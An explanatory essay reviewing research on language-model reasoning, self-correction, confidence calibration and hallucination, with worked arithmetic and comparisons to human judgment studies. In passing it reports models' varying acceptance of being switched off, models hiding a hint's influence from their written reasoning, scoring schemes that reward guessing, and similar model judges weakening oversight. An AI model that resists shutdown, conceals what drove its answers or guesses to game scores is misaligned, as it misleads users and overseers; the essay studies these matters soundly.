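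The researchers then added 8 or 16 examples of other students with their actual grades. All of the models became more accurate, and longer reasoning stopped making much difference for eight of the nine. Without this outside evidence, a model that reasoned for longer could build a plausible story about stress and sleep that nothing in the prompt contradicted. Similarly, Oskamp's clinicians became more confident as they read more about a patient, without becoming more accurate.

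In logic puzzles that require matching people to houses, jobs and so on, every model's longer answers were less accurate when it chose its own length. In the longest answers, the models tried one possibility after another and kept doubting deductions that were already sound. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, the results were mixed. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the amount increased. As with R1, some answers were probably long because something had already gone wrong.

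More reasoning also changed answers to questions with no factual answer key. On questions about being switched off, Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. For o3 the figure rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it hardly moved. If longer reasoning led toward a truth about such questions, one might expect the models to converge, but Sonnet 4 and o3 moved further apart. (The questions ask each model about itself, so different answers needn't contradict one another.)

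Gema and colleagues chose their tasks to find failures, so the results can't show how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. They also found that longer reasoning lowered performance only a little on older tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Making a model larger and having it reason longer therefore seem to cause different mistakes, and a finding about one may not apply to the other. All nine models date from 2025, and developers may since have trained newer ones to avoid these traps, so the percentages may not hold for 2026 models.

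### Motivated reasoning in AI models

An AI model might have picked up some habits of people who risk losing friends over unpopular opinions, even though it doesn't face that risk itself. It learns from text those people wrote, and developers train it to give answers that people rate highly.

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments that originally involved 8,558 people. In one of them, people read about an American energy law and said how much they supported it. Those who expected to have to justify their party allegiance moved closer to their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion of the law did not. The researchers gave the same material to ten language models without assigning them a party or personality.

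For each study, the researchers ranked the experimental conditions by how people had responded and by how each model responded, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are in the same order, and −1 means they are in reverse order. Of the 40 combinations of model and study, 18 gave no result because the model too often failed to answer. Only three of the other 22 correlations were significantly above zero, and the highest was 0.53. On the whole, the models did not react to the pressures in these experiments as people had.

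Reasoning training made no consistent difference to the models' correlation with people. The ten models came from five families, each with one reasoning model and one ordinary model. In the eight cases where both models in a family gave a result for the same study, the ordinary model's correlation was higher in five and the reasoning model's in three.

A low correlation doesn't mean a model is unbiased. A model with no party has no side to take when a prompt mentions party loyalty, but it could still lean the same way in every condition. Refusing to answer can also hide a leaning. The study shows that these models are poor substitutes for human participants, which was its main purpose, but it can't show whether they judge political evidence more fairly than people do.

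Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether models settle on an answer and then write reasons for it. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a particular option was right. They hinted at each option in turn, so most of the hints were wrong. If a model switched to the hinted option, they classed its reasoning as motivated.

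The hints came in three forms: an expert's opinion, a label in the question's formatting that marked one option as correct, or an answer that the model had supposedly already given and now had to explain. The supposed earlier answer changed the most responses, and the label changed the fewest. People in Trouche and colleagues' experiments were also less critical of arguments they thought were their own, though a model told to explain an answer may simply be following instructions.

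Following an expert's hint can be reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence. These cases are troubling because the model often left the hint out of its written reasoning and presented the answer as its own conclusion, which would have misled anyone using the reasoning to check the answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They trained a separate program to predict from this activity whether the model would switch to the hinted answer. Using only the activity from before the model wrote any reasoning, the program did about as well as another language model that read all of the reasoning, so the outcome was at least partly predictable before the reasoning began. The program did better still with the activity from the end of the reasoning.

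The smallest of the three models, Gemma-3-4B, followed hints most often. This is weak evidence that more able models are less likely to follow hints, because the other two came from different families with different training, and all three are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

Models stuck to their own answers most often on algebra problems and were much easier to sway on common-sense questions. In algebra, a model can work out the answer and see that the hint doesn't match it. There is less to calculate in a common-sense question, so the model can defend several of the options, as it could on most questions that have no answer key.

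## Whether AI models notice their own mistakes

A model that commits to a wrong answer early can still recover if it reviews its work critically. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without new outside information. A model that can't correct a mistake might still warn the user by stating low confidence, and a different model might catch what the first one missed.

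### Asking a model to review its answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models a question, told them to review their answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review included. Earlier studies that reported large gains from such reviews had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the models revised only wrong answers.

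With the same help from the answer key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. This is weak evidence that the reviews were any good, because each question has five options, and guessing at random among those not yet ruled out would have raised the score to 87.9% in the same two rounds.

Without the answer key, accuracy fell:

| | First answer | After two reviews |
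|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, school mathematics | 62.0% | 36.5% |

On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. On the common-sense questions, the request for a review may itself have suggested that the first answer was wrong, and several other options look plausible.

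The effect of a review on accuracy is

(share wrong × fraction of wrong answers repaired) − (share right × fraction of right answers spoiled)

This makes reviewing riskier for more capable models. Suppose a review corrects half of a model's wrong answers. A model that starts at 62% accuracy gains 19 points from these corrections, so its accuracy falls only if the review also makes more than 31% of its right answers wrong. A model that starts at 95.5% gains just over 2 points, so its accuracy falls if more than 2.4% of its right answers become wrong. GPT-4 changed its answers less often than GPT-3.5, but still often enough to lower its accuracy overall.

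These models are now three years old, and none of them had the training that makes current reasoning models recheck their steps.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the model responds to a user message containing a wrong solution. In the other, the model's own reply begins with the wrong solution, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there.

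Tsui tested 14 models that answered without long reasoning. Four of them were Qwen3 models, which also had training in long reasoning but ran with it switched off. The planted errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to mistakes in multi-step mathematics. These are the average shares of problems on which the models still reached the right answer:

| | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
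|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| Same error in the model's own reply | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Own reply, with "Wait" added after the error | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own reply ÷ success rate with it in the user's message)

Tsui tested Claude Sonnet 4 separately. It succeeded on 97.4% of the school problems when the error was the user's and 65.5% when the error was its own, a relative drop, or blind spot, of 33%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. Adding the word "Wait" reduced that average by 89.3%, so the models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed.

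Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several collections of example answers used to train ordinary chatbots, at least half of the examples contain no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. People who write example answers tend to leave out their false starts. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median numbers of such words per example are 30 and 170. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

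This is good evidence that reasoning training helps models notice mistakes, at least when long reasoning is switched on. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so a model loses nothing there by doubting itself. Huang and colleagues' results show that a model that also doubts right answers can lose more than it gains, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often "Wait" makes a model doubt a right answer.

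The planted errors were also easier to catch than real ones. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as a user's errors. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three, had corrected 65% of the planted errors in school mathematics when they were presented as a user's. Tsui treats the 4% to 11% as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model knows enough to catch. A model may lack the knowledge to recognize most of the rest, even when they appear to be someone else's.

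People did better in Trouche and colleagues' experiments, rejecting more than half of their own bad arguments when they thought a stranger had written them. However, the participants chose among five options on short logic problems, while many of the models' errors came from competition mathematics.

### Whether abler models repair fewer of their errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the more complex problems from a school mathematics benchmark, then asked each model to check and correct the solutions it had got wrong. The most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox:

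| | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 94.0% | 70.4% | 66.4% |
| Errors | 30 | 148 | 168 |
| Errors repaired | 5 (17%) | 43 (29%) | 45 (27%) |
| Errors left | 25 | 105 | 123 |

DeepSeek still finished with by far the fewest errors, so the paradox is no reason to prefer a weaker model.

The difference in repair rates could also be due to chance. DeepSeek repaired five of its 30 errors, and repairing eight would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. If its true rate were the same as GPT-3.5's, it would still repair five or fewer about 15% of the time. The difference was much clearer when the models had up to three rounds of checking and solving again. GPT-3.5 then repaired 68% of its errors, Haiku 61% and DeepSeek 20%.

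*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six leading models, nevertheless cites the paradox as a general finding about weaker and stronger models. It also reports that a model's explanation of its own error can conflict with its accuracy and confidence in other sessions, which is a reason not to trust such explanations without checking them.

One explanation for the paradox is that DeepSeek had already solved the easier problems, so its remaining errors were harder to repair. Li favors this explanation and has some data to support it. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly about it.

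Differences in the mix of errors could explain the gap in repair rates between DeepSeek and GPT-3.5, but probably not all the differences among the three models. If every model repaired 36% of its calculation mistakes and 11% of its other errors, the mix alone would produce repair rates of about 27% for GPT-3.5 and 17% for DeepSeek, which match what Li found. But Haiku, with 37% calculation mistakes, would repair 20% of its errors, and it actually repaired 29%. The error labels are also uncertain because each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so they may cover only some of its errors.

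A better test gives weak and strong models identical errors, as Tsui's benchmark does. When the error was planted in its own reply, Llama 3.1 8B recovered on 2% of the school mathematics problems, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B recovered on 28%. The smaller of two Qwen2.5 models recovered on 19%, and the larger on 58%. In the newer Qwen3 family, size made no clear difference. The larger models did not do much worse on the same errors in any family, so the paradox probably does come from the errors that stronger models still make.

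Those errors are still hard to catch, as in the earlier calculation with slips and false beliefs.

Li's other measurements show that noticing an error and correcting it can be only loosely connected. Haiku recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions but corrected 43, apparently because solving a problem again sometimes gives the right answer by luck. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its errors, but Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

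### Reflection on an open-ended task

Mathematics problems have one right answer, which makes errors easier to recognize. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) used a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. They asked eight models to write new puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with one right answer and a wrong answer that seems right at first. The puzzles could not be copies or close variations of those in published tests.

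Only 59 of the first 256 puzzles (23%) followed all the rules. The researchers told the models which puzzles had failed, asked for an explanation and advice, and let them try again. The average pass rate rose to 44%. This rate couldn't fall, because puzzles that had passed the first time stayed in the count.

A second attempt would have raised the pass rate even without any reflection. If each retry had the same 23% chance of success as a first attempt, the final rate would be

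0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 41%

Most of the improvement could therefore have come from trying again. The researchers split the task into two versions, and the same calculation gives different results for them:

| | First attempt | Expected from trying again | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a puzzle | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| Finding an existing trick question | 29% | 49% | 60% |

Reflection seems to have helped with finding existing questions, where the model has something definite to look for, but not with inventing new ones. (This treats all sessions as equally difficult. Retries may really be harder, since they replace puzzles that failed.)

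Failed retries broke the same rule as before 85% of the time, compared with an expected 75% if failures occurred at random in their usual proportions. In one case, o4-mini proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads spreading across a lake. Its written reasoning mentioned the rule against published test items but wrongly stated that the puzzle was not one of them. After being corrected, it proposed the same puzzle again with the same justification. This kind of repeated error is bias rather than variance, and more attempts won't remove it.

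Based on each model's average pass rates, the five reasoning models and the three other models both improved by about 22 percentage points. A separate analysis by Weatherhead and colleagues found slightly smaller gains for the reasoning models. Reasoning training nearly removed the blind spot for planted errors in mathematics, but it brought no visible advantage here, even though the researchers told the models which items were wrong.

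### Stated confidence

A model could still be useful if it reported low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. For each question, a model gave an answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

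The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, for example, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 was barely more accurate than the ordinary version (73% against 72%), but its expected calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version. The ordinary version gave a confidence of about 85% or 95% on more than four fifths of the questions. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on, and got worse when the researchers removed the passages in which a model considered alternatives or reversed a step. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when they had examples of such reasoning to imitate.

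The results for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to the last digit on every dataset. This may be a copying error, and if so there are only 30 separate comparisons. The pattern also holds in the other model families, so a copying error wouldn't change the conclusion much.

Good calibration on average doesn't tell a user which answers to distrust. For that, confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than tossing a coin:

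| | Ordinary Qwen2.5 | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 77% | 78% |
| Mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | 81% | 84% |
| Subjects other than mathematics (SuperGPQA) | 52% | 54% |

None of the six reasoning models exceeded 60% on the SuperGPQA questions in the bottom row. Reasoning training lowered their overall confidence but hardly helped anyone pick out the mistakes.

### More reasoning and more confidence

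*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of longer reasoning by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On graduate-level science questions, which extra reasoning can help a model work out, moving from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, and accuracy rose only a little while calibration error rose by much more.

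On questions that the models got wrong at every setting, confidence in the wrong answers rose with more reasoning, by about 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. The researchers suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought.

This last result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because a model's confidence in its wrong answers can rise even while it stays perfectly calibrated. A model that gets 60 questions in 100 right and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. If more reasoning lets it get 70 right and it always states 70%, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its confidence in the 30 answers that are still wrong has risen by 10 points. The SimpleQA result is stronger evidence of overconfidence because accuracy there had nearly stopped rising.

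Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They report that larger reasoning budgets made models worse at guessing how confident scientists are in statements about the climate, and made the guesses more overconfident. The statements came from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists label many of their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the models had to guess the hidden labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed 48.7% of 300 labels correctly, compared with 36.2% for three people who were not climate experts. When Gemini could search the web, it got 89.3% right.

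The test gives only limited support for the conclusion that models need evidence more than reasoning time, because it measures how well a model guesses what a group of scientists wrote, not how well it knows whether its own answers are likely to be right. The reports are also public, so a search may have found the sentence with its label attached. A small network trained on other labelled statements scored 53.7%, higher than every model without search, which suggests that the wording of a sentence partly reveals the answer.

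*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which eleven models were asked for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, along with a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The researchers had calculated the true figures from raw survey data, so most would not appear in that form on any web page. On matched questions, web search made the estimates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro significantly worse, perhaps because it turned up figures that were related but wrong for the question asked.

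The main experiment covered 400 questions. The models' 95% ranges contained the true figure only 9% to 44% of the time. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the best ranges would need to be more than three times as wide to reach 95%, and the worst about 17 times as wide.

Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 42.6% of the time, and those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. Extra reasoning brought no consistent benefit. It nearly halved GPT-5.2's typical error, from 71% to 37% of the true value, but made almost no difference to Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to get worse, though at the low reasoning setting it had failed to give usable answers to a fifth of the questions, probably harder ones. Across all the models, more reasoning produced somewhat wider ranges that were no more likely to contain the truth.

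These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Models trained to reason are better calibrated than models without that training. Once a model has been trained this way, additional reasoning helps when the answer can be worked out, but when the model lacks a fact, more reasoning adds little accuracy and sometimes makes it more confident. Many unchecked questions, such as what a tariff will do over twenty years, both require reasoning and depend on facts the model lacks.

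### False claims about people

Companies also count false statements directly. OpenAI has a test called PersonQA, which asks for facts about public figures, and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In April 2025, its system card for o3 and o4-mini gave these figures:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| False claims | 16% | 33% | 48% |

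The newer o3 was more accurate than o1 but made twice as many false claims. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said the cause needed more research.

If both rows are shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 therefore gave 29 more answers than o1, 12 of them right and 17 wrong on balance. If a user gains one point from a right answer and loses one from a wrong answer, o1 would score 31 and o3 would score 26. On this reading, o3 got more questions right, but o1 was more useful because it declined to answer more often. Training that scores a wrong answer the same as no answer would encourage guessing, though OpenAI didn't establish that this was the cause.

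Later models reversed the trend. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported that the share of factual claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3. The models could search the web in that comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from outside information.

Without web search, o4-mini answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The small reasoning version of GPT-5, a newer model, answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half of the questions. A model's rate of false claims therefore depends heavily on when it declines to answer, which developers can change without making the model more knowledgeable.

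### Another model as the check

If models correct a user's errors more readily than their own, passing each answer to another model, or to a fresh copy of the same one, might help. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy and asked it how likely the answer was to be right. When they told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became more confident. A neutral request slightly worsened calibration on average.

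Even the improvements may not show that the copies found mistakes. An instruction to look for flaws could make a model less confident in all its answers. If the model was overconfident, this would improve its calibration even if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Letting copies argue is no better. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems, and compared the debates with a simple majority vote over the same number of separate answers:

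| | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 answers | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 answers | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Both methods did better than a single answer, which was right 76.7% of the time, but the debate lost some of the benefit of having several answers. The copies read one another's work, which makes their later answers less independent. In the card-selection experiments, groups of people gained from discussion partly because members brought different ideas. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so their answers differ only by chance.

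A different model is more promising, provided that it makes different mistakes. To find out, researchers can't just count how often two models agree, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they erred independently, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. If they in fact agree on 94%, both must be wrong on 7%. The second model then exposes only 3 of every 10 errors that the first one makes. Statisticians express the excess agreement as a fraction of the most there could be:

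(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here it is 0.12 ÷ 0.18 = 0.67, where 0 would mean independent errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that AI models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which makes them less useful for checking one another. Its experiments with model judges covered dozens of models from several companies, ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. The judges tended to favor models similar to themselves, as one would expect if they share some of the false beliefs behind the answers they grade.

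Models can be useful judges even when they make similar mistakes. Weatherhead and colleagues used three models to decide whether each puzzle followed the rules, and had two graduate students check a fifth of the decisions. On a chance-corrected measure of agreement, the models' verdicts scored 0.54 against the students' final verdicts. The two students had scored 0.55 against each other before they discussed their differences. The models therefore agreed with the students about as closely as the students first agreed with each other, on a task where models had rarely followed the rules themselves.

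Another model is therefore a partial external check, and its value depends on which errors it shares with the model it is checking. A less capable model from another company may share fewer errors, but it may also be unable to follow a difficult proof or see why a subtle objection matters. Anyone choosing a checker would need to compare each candidate's errors with those of the model being checked on questions with known answers, then assume that the errors overlap to the same extent on questions whose answers are unknown.

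## Training people and machines to match confidence to accuracy

A reasoner who misses a mistake can still warn others by stating low confidence. Psychologists and AI researchers have tried to teach people and machines to do this by asking them for probabilities and scoring those against known answers. For unchecked reasoning, it matters whether the training still works after the scoring stops and the subject changes.

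### Training people

In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published a classic study on training people to match their confidence to their accuracy. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, they completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each and received detailed feedback after every session on how their probabilities compared with their results. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same outcome.

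Learning this fast suggests that people picked up a simple correction, such as lowering all their high numbers. Two hundred answers are enough to discover that "90% sure" means right about 75% of the time, but probably too few to learn which answers deserve more trust. When Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave the participants other probability tasks, the training helped modestly with several and not at all with two. This fits a simple correction, which would work on a new task only if people were overconfident by about the same amount there.

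Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues ran a much larger test, the Good Judgment Project, as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as a government falling by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases.

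Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training and teamwork both improved Brier scores. Calibration got better, and so did resolution, which is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't. Over four years of tournaments, Welton Chang and colleagues found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) puts the advantage of teams over individuals at 23%. A calibrated forecaster who always says 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and one who can always say 75% scores 0.1875, which is 11% better. An hour of training therefore improved scores by up to about as much as moving from 70% to 75% accuracy would.

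The project also put its best 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which did even better. Their success is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the members for their past results.

Don Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that the project's forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, and by 1 point if they had both training and a team. As news came in, the forecasters' confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate, whereas Oskamp's clinicians became more confident but not more accurate as they read more. Unlike the clinicians, the forecasters saw outcomes and scores throughout, and some of their questions, such as those about elections, got easier as the event approached.

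Chang and colleagues also found that cognitive ability and practice each improved accuracy, largely independently of the training, so there is no sign that ability made the training unnecessary. But the tournament could use only questions that would soon have an answer. It shows that an hour of training helps people forecast next year's politics, but not whether it would help them with questions about free will or the year 2050.

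### Scores that make honesty pay

Training of this kind needs a score that nobody can improve by misreporting, and the most obvious candidate fails. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p, announces q, and pays a penalty equal to the gap between q and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). She expects to pay

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

If p is above one half, the last bracket is negative, so her expected penalty shrinks as q rises and is lowest when she announces 100%. Someone who is 60% confident expects a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 60% and only 0.40 for announcing 100%.

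Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, removes the temptation:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The forecaster who believes 60% now expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.40 for claiming certainty. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

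A proper score only makes people report what they believe. If the belief is poorly supported, they find out when the outcome is known, as with any other score.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing

Most tests of language models ignore confidence when scoring answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a large part of why models make up facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

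Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. This idea goes back to Alan Turing. If that share is 20%, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has just finished pretraining to invent an answer to at least 20% of birthday questions.

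Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. OpenAI's summary of the work for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no available answer. But it also says false claims are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

The second part explains why models don't abstain more. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with any chance p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining always scores 0. Of the ten widely used benchmarks Kalai and colleagues looked at, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

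They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) In the following invented case, a model takes a test of 100 questions. On half of them it has a 95% chance of being right, and on the other half a 20% chance:

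| | Answers everything | Abstains on the doubtful half |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| Wrong answers | 42.5 | 2.5 |
| Score with no penalty | 57.5 | 47.5 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −70 | 40 |

Without the penalty, the model that makes 17 times as many mistakes gets the higher score. The SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers for this reason. Kalai and colleagues want every question to state the confidence threshold for answering, because a hidden penalty would favor models that happened to use the same threshold. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust to it and do best at every level.

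The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how much it explains is less clear, since developers don't have to maximize benchmark scores. OpenAI's small GPT-5 model, for example, lost a little accuracy on SimpleQA by declining to answer so often. The argument has since passed peer review and appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

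With a threshold, the user also learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. A patient considering surgery and someone settling a bet need different thresholds, and a stated probability would let each apply their own.

### Rewarding accuracy and candour together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build such a probability into the training of reasoning models. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of any stated confidence. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model outputs its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence q. The reward is the same 1 or 0, minus the squared gap between q and that number.

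A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals its chance of being right p. A model with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.64 if it says 80% and 0.60 if it says 100%. Because p² grows with p, the model also raises its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right can average at most 0.09.

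Neither half of the reward works alone. A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration error and accuracy were both zero.

The logarithmic score can cause the same failure even with the extra point for being right, because its penalties can outweigh that point. A model with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average if it gave its best answer and reported its confidence honestly, but 0 if it gave a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The honest answer scores higher on average only when its chance of being right is above about 65%.

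Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown lottery with five possible results and had to predict the next draw. The version trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the squared-gap version was right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated. On real questions, the logarithmic version didn't fall into this pattern, but it was slightly less accurate than the other.

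### What the training achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs that are mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six datasets not used in training. The last measure below is again the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one.

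| | Before training | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error (ECE) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: right answer more confident | 54% | 50% | 69% |
| Unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar datasets: calibration error (ECE) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar datasets: right answer more confident | 54% | 50% | 68% |

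On these figures, ordinary training improved calibration on the subject it covered and harmed it only on other subjects. But calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model's accuracy rose toward its stated confidence, not because it reported its uncertainty better. After RLVR, it stated a confidence of 90% to 100% almost every time, and its confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A model that always states 100% and is right 63% of the time has a calibration error of exactly 0.37.

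The harm to calibration on unfamiliar datasets may not extend to other models either. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models, RLVR left calibration error on these datasets at 0.48 in OLMo-2 and raised it from 0.28 to 0.29 in Qwen3-8B. RLCR reduced it to 0.20 and 0.17, respectively.

The comparison is also a little unfair to RLVR, because that model was not trained to state its confidence. The researchers obtained a confidence figure by adding a sentence to the end of its output. A stronger baseline is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, so RLCR's lead over it was small. But RLCR needs only one model, and it was clearly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar datasets (68% against 58%).

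Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from reflection. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis of its uncertainties reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis.

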